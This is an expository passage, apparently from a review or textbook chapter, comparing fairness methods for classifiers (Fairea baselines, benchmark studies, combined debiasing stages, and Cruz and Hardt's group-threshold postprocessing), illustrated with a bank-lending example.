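A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a useless but perfectly fair model scores badly. By this score, unconstrained models were competitive with fairness methods, although none had won under the 80% rule. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues scored poorly because its fairness changed only within a small part of the range of λ. Stretching that part of the range would raise the score without changing any model the method can produce. Fair efficiency also gives weight to thresholds that no lender would use.

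### The Fairea baseline

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, start from the observation that anyone can close a gap by making a model worse. They ask whether a fairness method does better than that. Chen and colleagues, three of whom helped to develop Fairea, describe the procedure:

1. Train the original model and measure its accuracy and fairness violation.
2. Pick 10% of its predictions at random and replace them with the majority class, which is the more common label in the data.
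3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, averaging over many random choices.
4. Plot the results and join them with a line, which is the baseline.
5. Plot each fairness method's model and see where it lies relative to the original model and the line.

Most of the bank's applicants (130 of 200) are unqualified, so refusal is the majority class. Replacing half of the predictions with refusals halves each group's acceptance rate and true positive rate, and so halves the gaps between groups. Replacing all of them closes both gaps, and the bank's decisions are correct for the 65% of applicants who would not have repaid.

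| Predictions replaced | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | True positive gap | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.735 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Fairea then sorts models into five regions:

- **Win-win:** more accurate and less biased than the original.
- **Good trade-off:** less biased and less accurate, but above the baseline.
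- **Poor trade-off:** less biased and less accurate, and below the baseline.
- **Inverted trade-off:** more accurate but more biased.
- **Lose-lose:** less accurate and more biased.

Lowering group B's threshold until the true positive gap is 0.10 gives the bank an accuracy of 0.80. This is a good trade-off under Fairea because the baseline's accuracy at the same gap is 0.735. But the wasteful random flipping described earlier also counts as a good trade-off, because it closes the gap at an accuracy of about 0.77, where the baseline's accuracy is only 0.65. Fairea can therefore identify a bad method, but a method that passes its test isn't necessarily competitive.

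Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 34% of cases were lose-lose and another 15% fell below the baseline. Max Hort's code repository for *Fairea* shows that the study used three base models (logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines) and repeated its tests on 50 splits. The total of 12 counts different settings of the same method separately, so postprocessing methods with several settings weigh more heavily in these percentages than they would if each method counted once.

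To rank methods within the good region, Fairea draws a vertical and a horizontal line from a model's point to the baseline and measures the area they enclose. This measure favors larger corrections. The bank's model with no gap in true positive rates and an accuracy of 0.78 gets four times the area of the one with a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.80, although both are on the same Pareto frontier. A bank that cares more about accuracy could reasonably prefer the model with the smaller area.

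Fairea does not work for the gap in error rates, the difference between groups in the share of all decisions that are wrong. Its baseline relies on the gap shrinking to zero when everyone gets the same decision. But if the bank refuses everyone, it is wrong about every qualified applicant, who make up 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap in error rates grows from 0.04 to 0.30 as accuracy falls, so the baseline shows no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their data and left the measure out of their Fairea analysis. The German credit models that seem to approve everyone also have gaps in error rates of 0.05 to 0.11, despite having no gap in acceptance rates.

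The method also fails for performance measures that concern only the majority class. For example, if the measure is the share of unqualified applicants refused, a model degraded to refuse everyone gets a perfect score and looks better than the original.

### What the main benchmarks cover

In the table below, several settings of one method count once.

| Study | Preprocessing | Inprocessing | Postprocessing | Datasets | Base models |
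|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 | Adult, German, COMPAS (two versions), Ricci | Support vector machine, decision tree, naive Bayes, logistic regression |
| Biswas and Rajan | 2 | 2 | 3 | Adult, German, Bank, Home Credit, Titanic | 40 Kaggle models |
| Jones and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 0 | Adult, German, Titanic, four synthetic | Seven, from logistic regression to boosted trees |
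| Hort and colleagues (Fairea) | 3 | 2 | 3 | From AIF360 | Logistic regression, decision tree, support vector machine |
| Chen and colleagues | 5, plus 1 mixed | 3 | 3 | Adult, German, COMPAS, Bank, medical survey | Logistic regression, support vector machine, random forest, four neural networks |
| Defrance and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 1 | Five US census tasks, school performance | Neural network |
| Oldfield and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 0 | Adult, German, COMPAS, Bank, medical survey | Logistic regression |

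Defrance and colleagues count two preprocessing methods, three inprocessing methods and one postprocessing method in Cruz and Hardt's study. The Fair Fairness Benchmark, another test suite, covers six methods, all inprocessing.

These studies are not fully independent, because at least five of the seven in the table use both Adult and German credit. A quirk of either dataset can therefore appear in several papers as if it were a general finding. The evidence on postprocessing is even narrower. Biswas and Rajan, Hort and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all relied on AIF360, whose three postprocessing methods are equalized-odds flipping, calibrated equalized odds and reject option classification. None of the three tested freely chosen thresholds for each group, the form of postprocessing that Cruz and Hardt, and also Defrance and colleagues, used.

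## Which stage did best when published methods were run with their usual settings?

Researchers often test fairness methods with the settings that the inventors or the software suggest. Before 2024, much of the evidence on the three stages came from two large studies of this kind. Islam and colleagues ranked postprocessing last for its balance of accuracy and fairness. Chen and colleagues ran far more tests and found that no method was best in every case. Their results varied more between methods at the same stage than between the averages for each stage.

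### Postprocessing in last place

Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 approaches on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. Seven of the variants were preprocessing methods, eight were inprocessing and three were postprocessing. The preprocessing and postprocessing methods used logistic regression as their base model, while the inprocessing methods trained their own models.

The usual settings differ in how much fairness they require. The disparate impact remover ran at full strength. A method by Celis and others was set to keep one group's rate at 80% or more of the other's, and a method by Kearns and others was set to allow a gap of up to 0.005, weighted by group size.

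On average, postprocessing was 2 to 5% less accurate than preprocessing and inprocessing methods with the same fairness target. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between preprocessing and inprocessing.

Their detailed results for Adult show where postprocessing did worse. The table below lists the methods that aim at demographic parity. The last column is the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates divided by the higher, so 1 means exact parity. Optimized preprocessing changes features and labels as little as possible while weakening the link between label and group. The high-confidence limit, by Thomas and others, accepts a model only if a statistical bound shows with 95% confidence that the gap between groups is within the limit.

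| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (logistic regression) | – | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Reweighing | Preprocessing | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Disparate impact remover | Preprocessing | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Optimized preprocessing | Preprocessing | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Correlation limit, fairness first | Inprocessing | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Correlation limit, accuracy first | Inprocessing | 0.82 | 0.74 |
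| High-confidence limit | Inprocessing | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Reject option classification | Postprocessing | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The reject option matched the fairness-first correlation limit on both measures and beat optimized preprocessing on both. The other six methods had an average accuracy of 0.77, only about one percentage point higher than the reject option's. Two methods that the study reported separately did better. Fair representations learned with an adversary reached an accuracy of 0.79 at the same ratio of 0.95, and exponentiated gradient reached 0.80 at a ratio of 0.90.

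Postprocessing did much worse on equalized odds:

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logistic regression) | – | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Correlation limit | Inprocessing | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Inprocessing | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | Inprocessing | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| High-confidence limit | Inprocessing | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
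| Equalized-odds flipping | Postprocessing | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Flipping lowered accuracy by six percentage points and left the gaps almost unchanged. This is strange because the method closes both gaps exactly on the data used to fit it, and Adult is a large dataset. Flipping also made the acceptance rates nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.97. Equalized odds would not make them equal here, because 32% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. The study may therefore have applied the method incorrectly, in which case its score is weak evidence about postprocessing.

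In both tables, how much accuracy a method lost also depended on its fairness target. Logistic regression started with a large gap in acceptance rates and small gaps in error rates, so methods for demographic parity had more to correct. They generally lost more accuracy than methods for equalized odds, and Islam and colleagues suggest this is because methods for demographic parity had to move the decision boundary further.

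### Why postprocessing might lose accuracy

Islam and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to postprocessing acting late, when the method has only the predictions and each person's group. It therefore cannot use the other features to choose whose decision to change. They also cite a theoretical result by Woodworth and others that correcting a predictor after training can be suboptimal when data are limited.

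The lack of features matters most for equalized-odds flipping and calibrated equalized odds, the two methods that change decisions at random. It matters less for group thresholds, because a good score already summarizes the information the features contain about a person's outcome. None of the three postprocessing methods in the study could set such thresholds freely, so the study is better evidence against those methods than against postprocessing as a whole. Cruz and Hardt later found the opposite ranking using equal base models and tolerances.

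The same lack of features could make postprocessing unfair to individuals. Islam and colleagues measured this by changing only a person's recorded sensitive attribute and checking whether the decision changed. On Adult, changing the recorded sex altered the decision for 7% of people under logistic regression, 21% under calibrated equalized odds and 35% under equalized-odds flipping. Some of the changes under the two postprocessing methods may be unrelated to sex, because a randomized method can give the same person different decisions on different runs.

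The problem did not affect all postprocessing methods, since the reject option stayed at 7%. It also occurred outside postprocessing, with exponentiated gradient scoring 16% or 18%, depending on its fairness target. The disparate impact remover and the correlation limit scored zero because they discard the sensitive attribute before training. Islam and colleagues therefore consider the measure too rigid. It compares only people who are identical apart from the sensitive attribute, so it can miss unequal treatment of people who are merely similar.

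### Where postprocessing did better

Postprocessing was generally the fastest stage. Islam and colleagues timed the methods on samples of 100 to 31,000 Adult records and with 2 to 10 features, subtracting the time logistic regression took by itself. More features did not slow postprocessing. Reweighing and the high-confidence limit were even faster, but most other preprocessing and inprocessing methods were slower. The slowest preprocessing methods included those that first identify which features the sensitive attribute influences. The running time of several preprocessing methods appeared to grow exponentially with the number of features.

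To test how the methods cope with bad data, Islam and colleagues damaged the COMPAS training records in three ways:

- They swapped each affected person's age and number of prior convictions.
- They rescaled the number of prior convictions and added noise to age.
- They deleted values for race and reoffending, then filled them in with standard software.

The errors affected 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of everyone else. This imitates settings such as healthcare, where records for some groups are less accurate than for others.

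The first two kinds of damage did not significantly affect the fairness of postprocessing, which does not use age or prior convictions directly. The third kind did, because postprocessing relies on the recorded group and label. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5%, and fairness on the targeted measure fell by 5 to 10%.

All three kinds of damage affected preprocessing and inprocessing, usually lowering accuracy by 5 to 10%. Methods for demographic parity typically stayed within 5% of their fairness on clean data, whereas methods that equalize error rates lost 8 to 20%. A method can still equalize acceptance rates when its predictions are poor, but equalizing error rates requires knowing who was classified correctly.

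These tests used one dataset with only three features besides race, so damaging two of them removed much of the useful information. The effects might be smaller on a dataset with dozens of features. The tests still show that a method can meet its target on faulty training data but miss it on the population it is supposed to serve.

Postprocessing was also the least sensitive to the base model. Islam and colleagues attached the preprocessing and postprocessing methods to five models on Adult: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbours model, which classifies people by the most similar past cases. Results varied considerably with preprocessing but only slightly with postprocessing. However, they had chosen each model's settings for accuracy on the original data. They recommend tuning the model again on the repaired data, which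 might reduce the variation.

### Seventeen methods and 938 combinations

Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods, counting different software settings separately. They used eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with a sensitive attribute, and seven base models. Optimized preprocessing was available for only six tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times, using a new random split each time, and compared the results with 50 unconstrained models.

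A change counted only if it was statistically significant. Performance fell in 53% of cases on average across eleven measures, including precision and recall. Accuracy alone fell in 66%. Fairness improved in 46% of cases on average, but this depended heavily on the measure. The gap in acceptance rates narrowed in 59% of cases and the gap in true positive rates in 52%, but the gap in overall error rates narrowed in only 24%.

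Chen and colleagues also judged each run against the Fairea baseline. Performance and fairness both got worse in 25% of runs, partly because they judged methods on measures the methods were not set to improve. When reject option classification was set to reduce the gap in acceptance rates, only 1.3% of runs worsened both that gap and accuracy. The same version worsened both accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates in 22.6% of runs.

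Fairway, which combines preprocessing and inprocessing, gave the best trade-off most often, but in only 30% of scenarios, including ties. It removes training examples with ambiguous labels, then searches for a model that balances performance and fairness. It was the best of the 17 methods at preserving accuracy but mediocre at closing gaps between groups, with an average rank of about 10 for gaps in acceptance rates.

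The winner also changed from task to task. The shares below can overlap because several methods could tie for first place.

| Task | Method most often best | Stage | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Fairness penalty and reject option (tied) | Inprocessing and postprocessing | 20% each |
| Adult, race | Disparate impact remover | Preprocessing | 46% |
| COMPAS, sex | Optimized preprocessing | Preprocessing | 77% |
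| COMPAS, race | Fairway | Preprocessing and inprocessing | 66% |
| German credit, sex | Method by Celis and others | Inprocessing | 63% |
| German credit, age | Method by Celis and others | Inprocessing | 67% |
| Bank, age | Calibrated equalized odds | Postprocessing | 57% |
| Medical survey, race | Reject option | Postprocessing | 39% |

Preprocessing looked best on COMPAS, while inprocessing looked best on German credit. On Adult, the stage that looked best changed with the sensitive attribute. The share of runs that were good trade-offs also varied with the base model, from 39% with logistic regression to 27% with random forests.

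### Large differences within each stage

In tests by Chen and colleagues, two preprocessing methods had such different effects that knowing only a method's stage would be little help in predicting its results. Reweighing caused a large loss of performance in 10% of scenarios, while learned fair representations did so in 89%. But learned fair representations also improved fairness in 71% of scenarios, more than any other method.

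Reweighing was the most reliable method under Fairea. In 77% of runs, it either improved both performance and fairness (27%) or achieved a good trade-off (50%). Chen and colleagues think it works well because it leaves the features and labels unchanged and so adds no noise to the data. But it gave the best trade-off in only 13% of scenarios. One likely reason is that Fairea's score favors large corrections, and reweighing's strength can't be adjusted.

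The postprocessing methods differed just as much. In the table below, the first four columns of numbers are average ranks among the 17 methods, and lower is better. Balanced recall is the share of qualified people classified correctly, averaged with the same share for unqualified people, so both classes count equally.

| Method and the measure guiding it | Accuracy | Balanced recall | Acceptance gap | True positive gap | Best trade-off |
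|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option, acceptance gap | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 17% |
| Reject option, average of true and false positive gaps | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 23% |
| Reject option, true positive gap | 11 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 19% |
| Equalized-odds flipping | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4% |
| Calibrated equalized odds, false negatives | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 7% |
| Calibrated equalized odds, false positives | 8 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 2% |
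| Calibrated equalized odds, both | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 0% |

Calibrated equalized odds preserved accuracy fairly well but did little to improve fairness. With the setting that combines both error rates, it improved fairness in 23% of scenarios, and 68% of its runs lost both fairness and performance. Flipping was good at closing gaps but rarely gave the best trade-off, as expected of a method that chooses people at random. The reject option ranked poorly on accuracy but well on balanced recall, and two of its three versions were among the five methods that most often gave the best trade-off.

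The difference between accuracy and balanced recall matters because a large majority of people in four of the eight tasks have the unfavorable label. On these tasks, a model can be accurate while finding few of the qualified people. A method that accepts more of them may be less accurate but still more useful to a bank that wants to find good borrowers.

In these tests, a method's stage was a weak predictor of its performance, because methods within a stage differed more than the stage averages did. Methods' shares of best results averaged about 15% for preprocessing, 15% for inprocessing and 10% for postprocessing, excluding Fairway, which uses two stages. Individual shares ranged from 6 to 27% for preprocessing, 8 to 18% for inprocessing and 0 to 23% for postprocessing. Postprocessing's average is low largely because it counts calibrated equalized odds three times.

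### Do gains add up across stages?

Since bias can enter a system at several points, a developer might repair the data, train a fair model on it and then adjust the decisions. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested such combinations using nine methods from AIF360. They ran each method alone and in 50 combinations of two or three stages on the Adult, German credit, COMPAS and Bank datasets. They used logistic regression or compatible linear methods throughout, kept the default settings and averaged the results over three random splits.

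Two methods were usually fairer than one, but a single method was fairer in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third was as likely to reduce fairness as to improve it. Performance kept falling, however, and was worse with three methods than with two in 75% of comparisons. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest stopping at two in most cases.

These comparisons count how often fairness improved, not by how much. Combining three methods did have an advantage on a stricter test, raising the share of group gaps smaller than one percentage point from 2% with no method to 12%. But two methods were enough to reduce the average difference in acceptance rates from 12 percentage points to 5, and adding a third did not reduce it further.

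Which methods were combined mattered more than how many. The combination of optimized preprocessing, the method by Kearns and others, and the reject option appeared in the top ten more often than any other across the eleven measures of fairness and performance. When equalized-odds flipping replaced the reject option, the combination appeared in the bottom ten most often. But it also ranked first for equal acceptance rates and equal false negative rates, so whether it was one of the best or one of the worst depended on how much weight the user gave to those two measures.

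Ghai and colleagues also take the many combinations in their top ten lists as evidence for combining stages, but 50 of the 60 options were combinations, so ten options drawn at random would include about eight. On a measure of whether similar people receive similar decisions, for example, combinations took nine of the top ten places. Calibrated equalized odds used alone came last on the measures based on acceptance rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, although both studies used the same AIF360 code.

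In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) ran a newer test with 12 methods and seven types of model. They began with synthetic medical data and built most of the datasets to contain a kind of bias that a particular method should correct. They measured gaps between groups defined by both race and gender.

| Average change on synthetic data | One method | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
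| Reduction in equalized-odds gap | 0.0175 | 0.0331 |
| Reduction in acceptance gap | 0.0153 | 0.0285 |
| Loss of accuracy | 0.0036 | 0.0206 |

Combining methods nearly doubled the average fairness gain but made the loss of accuracy almost six times as large. If gains added up, two average methods would reduce the equalized-odds gap by 0.035 and three by about 0.053. The actual average reduction was slightly below 0.035. This is only a rough check, because combinations varied widely, from reducing the gap by 0.938 to increasing it by 0.234.

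The results were much worse on real patient records. Souligne and colleagues predicted which of 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, would have a stroke within two years. With a single fairness method, the equalized-odds gap shrank in only 22.3% of runs and grew by 0.072 on average. With combined methods, it shrank slightly more often, in 26.2% of runs, but the average increase was larger, at 0.163.

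This was a hard test because the researchers trained the models on patients from six US states and tested them on later patients from five others. The stroke rate was 7% in the training group and 15% in the test group, and the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28%. A correction that fits one population may not fit another, and stacking several corrections may compound the error. The synthetic tests are probably too favorable, because the researchers had matched the bias to the methods.

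Smaller experiments also found little benefit from adding stages. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports one case in which reweighing alone produced an almost fair model, leaving little for later stages to correct. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) applied inprocessing until the gap fell below a set level, then switched to postprocessing. The result usually lay between those of the two methods used alone.

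Some combinations worked well on the stroke data. The best one combined a random forest with reweighing and an ensemble, which averages several models trained on samples with equal numbers from each group. It reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and slightly raised accuracy. Adding the reject option halved the acceptance gap, from 0.012 to 0.006, but increased the equalized-odds gap to 0.018.

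The base model made an even larger difference. Without any fairness method, the random forest had a gap of 0.063, compared with 0.360 for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting with almost the same accuracy. The most successful combination that Souligne and colleagues list for LightGBM used three fairness methods and reduced the gap only to 0.346, so a hospital would have done much better by switching to the random forest.

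## What happens when the base model and the tolerance are also made equal?

A fairness method can outperform others because it started from a more accurate model, or because it was allowed to leave a larger gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt argue that both problems had distorted earlier comparisons with postprocessing. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, they removed both problems and trained about 11,000 models. Setting group-specific thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of equalized-odds violation.

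The paper's authors had each helped create one of the methods they compared. Hardt co-invented the postprocessing method, and Cruz co-created FairGBM, an inprocessing method.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

The first error is comparing methods that use different base models. Suppose a researcher sets group thresholds on a logistic regression and compares the result with a fairness-constrained gradient boosting model. Gradient boosting usually predicts better on tabular data, so the constrained model may perform better even if its method of closing the gap is worse.

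The second error is to require exact equality only of postprocessing. Most preprocessing and inprocessing methods leave some gap between groups' error rates, whereas researchers typically ran postprocessing until the rates were equal. Cruz and Hardt think the main reason was practical. A simple search finds the thresholds for exact equality, but popular software had no efficient way to find the best thresholds for a gap of, say, 0.05.

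They supplied one in the form of a linear program, a type of optimization that standard software solves quickly. It works on each group's ROC curve, the curve of false and true positive rates that different thresholds can achieve. Together with the points that randomizing between thresholds can reach, this curve encloses a region for each group, and the program picks one point in each region. With equal costs for both kinds of error, it minimizes

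P(Y = 0) × FPR + P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates for all applicants together. For every pair of groups a and b, it requires that

|FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r

With r = 0, every group must be at the same point, and that point must lie in all the regions. A larger r lets each group stay closer to its own best point.

The bank example shows how much the tolerance matters, even when the bank has only hard decisions. Each group's ROC curve then has one point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its useful region is a triangle. Under exact equalized odds, both groups must operate at the point where the edges of their triangles cross, which is the same point that the random flipping described earlier produced.

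| Tolerance | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (original decisions) | 0.200, 0.800 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.820 |
| 0.10 | 0.175, 0.700 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.801 |
| 0.067 | 0.167, 0.667 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.795 |
| 0 | 0.156, 0.625 | 0.156, 0.625 | 0.767 |

To meet a tolerance of 0.10, the bank refuses one in eight of the people it had accepted in group A and does not change any decisions in group B. This lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while exact equality lowers it by 5.3. Closing the first two-thirds of the gap lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and closing the last third lowers it by another 2.8, because the bank must then change decisions in both groups.

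Suppose an inprocessing method reaches an accuracy of 0.79 with a violation of 0.10. It appears to beat exact postprocessing by more than two points, but it loses by about one point when both methods are given the same tolerance.

### Unprocessing

The linear program handles unequal tolerances but not unequal base models. To handle those, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which takes a fairness-constrained model and resets its group thresholds to maximize accuracy alone. If π_r(f) is the model f after the linear program adjusts it to tolerance r, the unprocessed model is π_∞(f), with no limit on the fairness violation.

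For example, suppose a vendor offers the bank a constrained model with an accuracy of 0.81 and a violation of 0.05. The bank's own model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a violation of 0.20, so neither model is better on both measures. When the bank unprocesses the vendor's model, its accuracy rises to 0.84 and its violation to 0.19, so it now beats the bank's model on both. The vendor's model therefore has better scores, and the bank can set its own thresholds on them.

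Unprocessing barely changes a model trained for accuracy alone. Such a model tends to be calibrated in each group, so the most accurate threshold is the same for every group. That threshold is 0.5 if false positives and false negatives count equally.

On one census task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed models from the two strongest inprocessing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM. On a plot of accuracy against fairness violation, these models had little or no overlap with the unconstrained ones before unprocessing, but clearly overlapped with them afterwards. Training with a fairness constraint had mostly changed the decisions made from the scores, which were about as accurate as they were without the constraint.

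### Eleven thousand models

The study used four base models: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. It combined them with five fairness methods:

- Learned fair representations (preprocessing).
- The correlation remover, which strips out the linear relationship between the features and the sensitive attribute (preprocessing).
- Exponentiated gradient (inprocessing).
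- The grid-search version of exponentiated gradient (inprocessing).
- FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints (inprocessing).

Not every method works with every base model. The compatible combinations and the four base models alone made 20 setups. Cruz and Hardt trained each with 50 randomly chosen configurations, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. This favored the preprocessing and inprocessing methods, since postprocessing itself has no settings to tune.

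Five of the eleven scenarios used tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with the four largest racial groups. Another five repeated those tasks with only white and Black respondents, and one used a medical survey called MEPS. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of faults in how its data were gathered, and German credit because it is small, old and unreliable about applicants' sex.

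Each census scenario followed the same steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on a separate 20%, the validation set, and pick the most accurate.
3. Use the linear program on the validation set to adjust that one model to a series of tolerances, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the adjusted versions with the 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

The model in step 2 was chosen without regard to fairness, but its adjusted versions matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of violation in all eleven scenarios. "Matched" means that any shortfall was within the 95% confidence interval.

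Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best frontiers when combined with gradient boosting, and neither was consistently better. The preprocessing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could make the violation very small, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

Postprocessing was also much faster. Its linear program usually took a few seconds, whereas exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as training the base model once. With postprocessing, a bank can also change its tolerance later without retraining.

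Part of this result follows almost automatically from the method. If a model makes decisions by applying a threshold to its scores, those decisions are among the linear program's options, so postprocessing the scores can't do worse than the model itself on the data used to set the thresholds. The empirical finding is that one set of scores, chosen for accuracy, was competitive with 999 others at every tolerance. This wasn't guaranteed, because some less accurate models could have kept more of their accuracy as the tolerance tightened.

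The scenarios also differ in how much evidence they provide. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address had violations below 0.01, so there was almost no violation to reduce. On MEPS, which has 49,075 records, the confidence intervals were wide, so a match there is weak evidence. The strongest evidence comes from the five four-group tasks, which have between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records each.

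### When the most accurate model came from a fairness method

On three of those five tasks, the model that won on accuracy had itself been through preprocessing or inprocessing.

| Task | Prediction | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Household income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting alone |
| Public coverage | Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting alone |
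| Travel time | Length of commute | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover |
| Employment | Whether a person has a job | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover |
| Mobility | Whether a person has moved home | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search |

The study supports searching widely for the model with the most accurate scores, including models trained with fairness methods, and then setting a threshold for each group. It doesn't directly show that a developer who trained only ordinary models would have done equally well on the travel time, employment and mobility tasks.

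It also doesn't show that fairness methods are needed to get the best scores. Six of the 20 pairings used gradient boosting, with 50 models each, and only one of those six was gradient boosting alone. If all six were equally good, a model trained with a fairness method would win five times out of six by chance, so three wins out of five are no sign that these methods improve the scores.

Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have exceeded the test accuracy of plain gradient boosting partly because they can use far more computation in training. They also cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels. Whatever the cause, the winning models won because of their accurate scores, since unprocessing had already removed the fairness of their decisions.

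### Why accurate scores can be enough

Hardt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this result in 2016. Suppose the bank knew each applicant's true probability of repaying, given all the features and the sensitive attribute. They proved that group thresholds on this probability, called the Bayes optimal score, are as accurate as any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, provided the thresholds are randomized where necessary.

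To see why, suppose two applicants from the same group each have a true probability of 0.7 of repaying, and nothing else in their records helps to predict which of them will. A rival classifier might use those records to accept one and refuse the other, but accepting the same share of such applicants at random would give the same expected accuracy and error rates. The bank can therefore replace any classifier with a rule that depends only on the score and the group, without changing expected accuracy or error rates. The argument works for any fairness measure that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions, such as demographic parity.

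Real scores are only estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also limited how much an imperfect score can cost:

loss(Ŷ) ≤ loss(Y*) + 2√2 × d(R, R*)

Here Y* is the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds, and Ŷ is the one the bank gets by postprocessing its own score R. The last term measures how far R is from the Bayes-optimal score R*. Within each group and outcome, the share of people above a given threshold can differ between the two scores, and d is the largest such difference for any group, outcome and threshold.

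If that difference is one percentage point, postprocessing can lower accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points. The accuracies of competing methods often differ by less than that, and nobody can measure d on real data because the true probabilities are unknown. The theorem therefore explains why postprocessing can do well, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The guarantee also depends on having scores. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) separates postprocessing that changes hard decisions from postprocessing that sets thresholds on a score, and notes that thresholding guarantees the best performance if the score is Bayes optimal.

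### When correcting a model afterwards fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases where postprocessing does no better than guessing, although an accurate and fair classifier exists. Suppose half of all applicants repay, including 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. Group membership alone then predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. One other feature predicts it correctly 80% of the time and, among people with the same outcome, is unrelated to group.

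If the bank trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible, the classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0. This is 90% accurate but extremely unfair. Postprocessing can't repair it, because everyone in a group gets the same decision, whether they are good or bad borrowers. Postprocessing can equalize the error rates only by treating both groups identically, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be 80% accurate.

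Scores would rescue postprocessing here. The feature and the group together divide applicants into four types, and Bayes' rule gives their true chances of repaying:

| | Feature favourable | Feature unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accepts exactly the people with the favourable feature. The bank then gets the fair classifier with 80% accuracy. In this example, the damage came from reducing the scores to hard decisions before correcting them.

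The problem is harder to avoid in their other example. Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model so that in effect it can use only one input, as a very simple scorecard might. The trained model uses group membership, which is the best single predictor, and ignores the other feature. The scores are then also identical within each group, so thresholds can't help. Training with a fairness constraint would have produced a model that uses the other feature instead. Postprocessing can therefore fail badly if the base model is too simple to keep the information needed for a fair decision.

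Woodworth and colleagues concluded that developers must consider fairness during training, but their procedure also uses postprocessing. It trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining gap. They proved that this makes nearly the best possible use of the data, although the training step is too hard to compute exactly in general.

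Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of these failures in any of their scenarios. They think gradient boosting produces nearly Bayes-optimal scores on large tables, but acknowledge that its scores may be further from optimal on smaller ones.

### Why the two rankings disagree

In 2022, Islam and colleagues ranked postprocessing last, finding it 2 to 5% less accurate than methods at the other stages. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the ranking.

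| | Islam and colleagues | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Postprocessing for equalized odds | Random changes to hard decisions | Group thresholds on scores |
| Gap that postprocessing may leave | None | Any chosen tolerance |
| Base model for postprocessing | Logistic regression | Most accurate of 1,000 models |
| Tuning of rival methods | Usual settings | 50 configurations per pairing |
| Size of datasets | 1,000 to tens of thousands | 49,000 to 2.3 million |
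| Fairness measures | Five, including demographic parity | Equalized odds |

No one appears to have repeated the earlier study while changing these features one at a time, so we can only infer how much each contributed.

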